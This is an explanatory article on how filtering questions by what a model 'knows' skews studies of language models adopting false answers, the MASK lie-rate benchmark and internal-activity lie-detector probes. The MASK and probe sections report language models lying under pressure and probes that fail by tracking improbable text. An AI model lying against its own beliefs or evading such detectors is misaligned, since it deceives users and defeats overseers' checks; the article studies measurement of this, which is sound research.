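The published counts set limits on both parts. The 2B model resisted on only 10 of its 97 questions, so it must have adopted the false answer on at least 68 of the 78 shared ones. The 45-point fall equals 35 shared questions, so the 9B model adopted the false answer on 33 to 43 of them (42–55%). It also adopted the false answer on 116 to 126 (56–60%) of the 209 other questions it had passed. The 2B model had failed nearly all of those 209, and the filter added them only to the 9B model's score, which made the 9B model look less resistant by comparison.

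The same thing happened with larger models. Dutta and colleagues repeated the test on 300 questions with six models accessed through online services. The table shows how adoption of the false answer changed from the first model in each pair to the second. The figures for own questions are calculated from the published counts.

| Pair of models | Change on own questions | Change on shared questions | Shared questions |
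|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B to 9B | −34.3 points | −44.9 points | 78 |
| GPT-OSS 20B to 120B | −5.9 | −7.1 | 126 |
| Gemma 4 26B to 31B | −0.5 | −0.8 | 124 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B to Qwen 3.8 27B | +11.2 | +15.8 | 120 |

The differences were larger on the shared questions for every pair, although the Gemma difference is small enough to be chance. The last pair shows the cause most clearly. The same reasoning as before implies that Qwen 3.6 adopted the false answer on only 3 to 8 of the 120 shared questions, but on 8 to 13 of the 34 that it alone had passed. Those 34 questions were less than a quarter of its set but accounted for at least half of its failures.

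The shared set is therefore the fairer basis for comparing models, because differences in score can't come from differences in the questions. But it is small and unrepresentative. Its 78 questions are 80% of those the 2B model passed and only 27% of those the 9B model passed, so they are of little use for measuring how the larger model handles facts that a small one lacks. With so few questions, the 45-point fall has a margin of error of at least 11 points either way. The weakest model also limits how many questions the set can contain. Including the smallest DeepSeek model would have left at most 22.

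Using the same questions also doesn't ensure that the models have stored the answers equally firmly. Two models can pass the same two-wording test even if one would give the right answer in 99% of samples and the other in 70%. In *ParamMute*, models kept to their memory answers more often when their samples had agreed, which suggests that this difference matters. The 45-point fall may come partly from the larger model's firmer memories and partly from its greater resistance to pressure.

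### Questions that an earlier filter selected

Questions selected for one experiment can carry over into the next. Dutta and colleagues had two people check 690 of their questions for errors and ambiguity, then reran the test on 300 that passed. Of those 300, 62 came from a set that an earlier step had screened for questions that Qwen 3.5 4B and Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly. These 62 questions accounted for 57 of the 98 cases in which Llama 3.2 3B adopted the false answer. When asked again in the same conversation, Llama gave the right answer in 21 of those 57 cases (37%), compared with 7 of the other 41 (17%).

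Its overall rate rose from 8.0% in the first run to 28.6% in the rerun. Dutta and colleagues warn that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier screening changed the questions. The increase therefore doesn't show how much removing faulty questions affected the rate.

Faulty questions mostly affected which questions passed the filter. In the human check, 43% of the PopQA questions passed, compared with 84% of those from NQ-Open. For the six larger models, questions that passed the human check were 21 percentage points more likely to pass the two-wording test than those that failed it. Among questions that passed the two-wording test, the rates at which models adopted the false answer differed by only 3 points between sound and faulty questions, which could easily be chance. Faulty questions would therefore distort a count of what a model knows much more than they distorted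 this measure of resistance to false answers.

Dutta and colleagues also tried using consistency to repair answers. When a model changed its answer during a conversation, they asked it the question in two wordings, each in a new conversation, and used the answer if the two agreed. This reduced persistent false answers from 2 in 200 to none. But when the user's correction was true, the number of right answers fell from 163 in 200 to zero, because the new conversations left out the correction and the evidence for it.

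### When a missing belief lowers the lie rate

In the honesty test MASK, Ren and colleagues give models 1,500 prompts that create a reason to say something false, such as a request to write a misleading press statement. They check what the model believes with neutral prompts, asking for the same fact three times and, for true-or-false statements, adding two questions about related details. They record "no belief" both when the model doesn't know and when its answers conflict. A language model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claims. The final verdicts matched human labels 86.4% of the time in a sample of 150 examples.

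A model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief. The main lie rate divides the number of lies by all the examples, including those where the model has no belief and so can't lie. The rate is therefore a product:

lie rate = share of examples with a belief × share of those beliefs the model lies about.

Suppose two models each lie about half of their beliefs, and a consistency check finds beliefs on 90 of 100 examples for the first model and 60 for the second. Their lie rates over all 100 examples are 45% and 30%. The second model looks more honest only because it failed the consistency check more often.

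This could affect one of the paper's main findings. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation had lower honesty scores, with a rank correlation of −0.60. But larger models also gave consistent answers more often, which gave them more opportunities to lie. In an appendix, Ren and colleagues remove the examples without a belief and recalculate the scores. The correlation stays negative but becomes weaker, and it disappears on a stricter measure that counts a lie if the model lies in any of ten attempts.

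Changing the denominator can also reverse a ranking. The last column below is calculated from published results for three old models.

| Model | Lied, all examples | Clearly honest, all examples | Lies as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 49% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.9% | 24.7% | 65% |

Llama 3.2 1B has the lowest lie rate of the three but lied in about half of the cases where it took a clear position on something it believed. Unlike the measure in the appendix, the last column also leaves out evasive replies, and a model may evade a question to avoid lying. Still, the column shows that a lie rate of 13.1% reveals little about the honesty of a model that seldom has both a recorded belief and a clear statement to compare.

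Removing examples on which a model has no belief creates another problem, because each model is then scored on its own set of beliefs. In the example above, suppose the first model's 90 beliefs include all 60 of the second model's. The first model might lie about 20 of those 60 and about 25 of its other 30. Both models would still lie about half of their own beliefs, but on the shared beliefs the first would lie 33% of the time and the second 50%. To show this, a study would need to report the rate over all examples, over each model's beliefs and over the shared beliefs.

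### Testing lie detectors only on well-known facts

A lie detector for language models is usually a probe that predicts from a model's internal activity whether its answer is honest. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested nine such probes on answers that models gave while playing characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's default belief, meaning what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie.

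To check the default belief, they sample five answers to each question at temperature 1 and discard the question if the assistant's answer isn't the true one. In stating this rule, they don't say how many of the five answers must be right or how many questions they discarded. The number required could matter a great deal. A model that gives the true answer 90% of the time would pass the check on 99% of questions if at least three answers had to be right, but on only 59% if all five did.

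The study avoids the problem of different question sets by keeping a question only if all three of its models give the true answer as an assistant and the false one in character. This left 1,486 questions and 8,916 answers, two per question from each model.

Keeping only true beliefs limits what the test can show. On every remaining question, the model's belief is true, so a probe that detected whether a statement is true would get the same score as one that detected whether the model believes it. To distinguish the two probes, researchers would need questions on which the model consistently believes something false, and the filter removes those.

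A filter for consistently right answers also tends to select answers to which the model assigns a high probability. In this dataset, the honest answer was more probable than the lie in 83.1% of pairs, and the filter presumably contributed to that. A probe could then seem to detect lies when it only detects improbable text. Von Klinski and colleagues tested for this with a separate set of questions on which the false answer was always more probable. With Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of one earlier probe fell from 0.862 on the role-play answers to 0.399 on these questions, which is worse than guessing, while several other probes stayed close to 1.

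### Grading facts instead of discarding them

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by keeping every question and recording how well the model knows the answer. SliCK, which Gekhman and colleagues introduced in 2024, sorts facts into four grades. A fact is "highly known" if the model's most likely answer is always right, whichever worked examples come before the question, and "maybe known" if that answer is only sometimes right. It is "weakly known" if the right answer appears only in random samples, and "unknown" if it never appears.

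They used the grades to study fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. The model learned unknown facts slowly, and as it learned them, it made more mistakes about facts it had known before. Training on maybe-known facts gave the best results overall, better than training on highly known facts alone. A strict consistency filter would have removed many of these useful examples.

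Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, later applied the four grades to knowledge conflicts. They took 32 samples per question at temperature 0.5 and graded each fact by the share of right answers:

| Grade | Share of right answers |
|---|---|
| Highly known | 85% or more |
| Maybe known | 30% to below 85% |
| Weakly known | Above 0% but below 30% |
| Unknown | 0% |

They then gave the model passages in which they had moved a date by 20 to 200 years. As the dates became less plausible, the model soon stopped following the passages on highly known facts. On weakly known and unknown facts, it followed the passages more than 70% of the time, even when the date was absurd.

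When studies report results for each grade, readers can tell whether two studies differ because the models behave differently or only because the mix of questions differs. Suppose a model follows false passages on 20% of highly known facts and 75% of unknown ones. The same model would follow false passages 31% of the time in a study where 80% of the facts are highly known and the rest unknown, and 53% of the time in one where 40% are highly known.

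The grades still depend on the sampling. If a model gives the right answer 5% of the time, there is a 19% chance that all 32 samples miss it and the fact counts as unknown. The same grade can also mean different things in different studies. A fact that the model gets right in 80% of samples, and always when it takes its most likely answer, is "highly known" in the original scheme but only "maybe known" in Zhou and colleagues' version.

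### Screening for knowledge and for its absence

Two studies from late 2026 used filters for opposite purposes. Luo and colleagues wanted questions that all their models could answer, so that a false document would contradict something each model had stored. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) wanted questions that their model could not answer, so that memory would not influence its choice between two documents.

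Luo and colleagues had a language model screen 150 exam questions in health, psychology and economics, and it removed the 8 without a plausible wrong answer. They then kept only the questions that every model got right at least 80% of the time, which left 86 of the 142.

This screening directly affects the results. The language model also chose the most convincing wrong answer to each question, and the false document supported that answer. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible false documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, so models will probably flag fewer false documents in a study that selects plausible ones.

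In a comparison with two older datasets, Luo and colleagues applied the same 80% rule to five samples per model at temperature 1. Unreadable replies don't count, which makes the rule less strict: a model with only one readable reply would score 100% if that reply was right. A model that guesses at random gets at least four out of five right 19% of the time with two options, 1.6% of the time with four and 0.05% of the time with ten. The PopQA questions in the comparison had two options and the exam questions had up to ten. Requiring all five models to pass makes lucky guesses much rarer, but the same threshold still gives weaker evidence of knowledge on some datasets than on others.

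Assefa and Cho studied whether a model mentions that two documents in its prompt disagree. Their main model was Qwen 3.5 0.8B, which they chose partly because a small model is less likely to answer from memory. They then checked its memory by asking it the questions without the documents. They labelled 1,131 of the 1,386 questions (82%) as unknown because the reply contained neither document's answer. The model gave the correct answer to 175 questions and the false document's answer to 34, and its other 46 replies were ambiguous.

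They describe this check as "not proof of absent knowledge". Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that the label is usually right for a model this small but would often be wrong for a frontier model.

Failing to detect a stored fact does more harm in studies that need questions the model can't answer than in most of the studies described so far, because it puts a question in the set that doesn't belong there. In a study that needs questions the model can answer, the same mistake only loses a usable question. Stricter tests of recall miss more stored facts, so researchers who need questions the model can't answer should use a lenient test and treat even one right answer in many samples as a sign of knowledge.

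Assefa and Cho also show how to check whether a filter affected a result. They took 141 questions on which Qwen had given a one-sided answer despite an instruction to mention any conflict. They got the model to acknowledge the conflict on 58 of them (41%) by adding two fixed patterns to its internal activity. The model acknowledged the conflict on 46 (42%) of the 109 questions that they had labelled unknown. They published both figures, so readers can see that this result hardly depended on the filter.

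### What a study should report

To make filtered results comparable, a study should report:

- the exact prompts, including every rewording
- the number of answers to each prompt, the temperature and any limit on length
- the required reply format, and what happens to abstentions and unreadable replies
- how answers are compared, and how often that comparison agrees with people
- the number of answers that must match, and whether they must also be right
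- the number of questions each model has left after each step, by dataset and type of question
- any earlier screening of the questions
- the main result on each model's own questions, on the shared questions and, where possible, without the filter.

The reply format can change which questions pass the filter. When Dutta and colleagues let a Qwen model answer in plain text, their program couldn't grade 19 of its 60 initial answers. When they required a structured format and limited replies to 32 tokens, some replies were malformed, which again changed which questions passed. The rate at which models adopted false answers varied less.

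Technical settings can also affect results. Dutta and colleagues reran one test with the same model (Llama 3.2 3B), questions and 46 conversations, after correcting the order of the fields in the requested reply and using the same random seed throughout each case. The number of right answers rose from 7 to 16. The researchers don't identify the cause, and the two runs took place at different times. Saving the complete requests and replies would make such differences easier to trace.

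Most of these details take little space to report. For the three Qwen 3.5 models, a summary could read: "We asked 1,500 questions in two wordings, once each at temperature zero, and required both answers to be right. The 2B, 4B and 9B models passed 97, 241 and 287 questions, and all three passed the same 78. From the smallest model to the largest, adoption of the false answer fell by 34 points on the questions each model had passed and by 45 points on the 78 shared questions."
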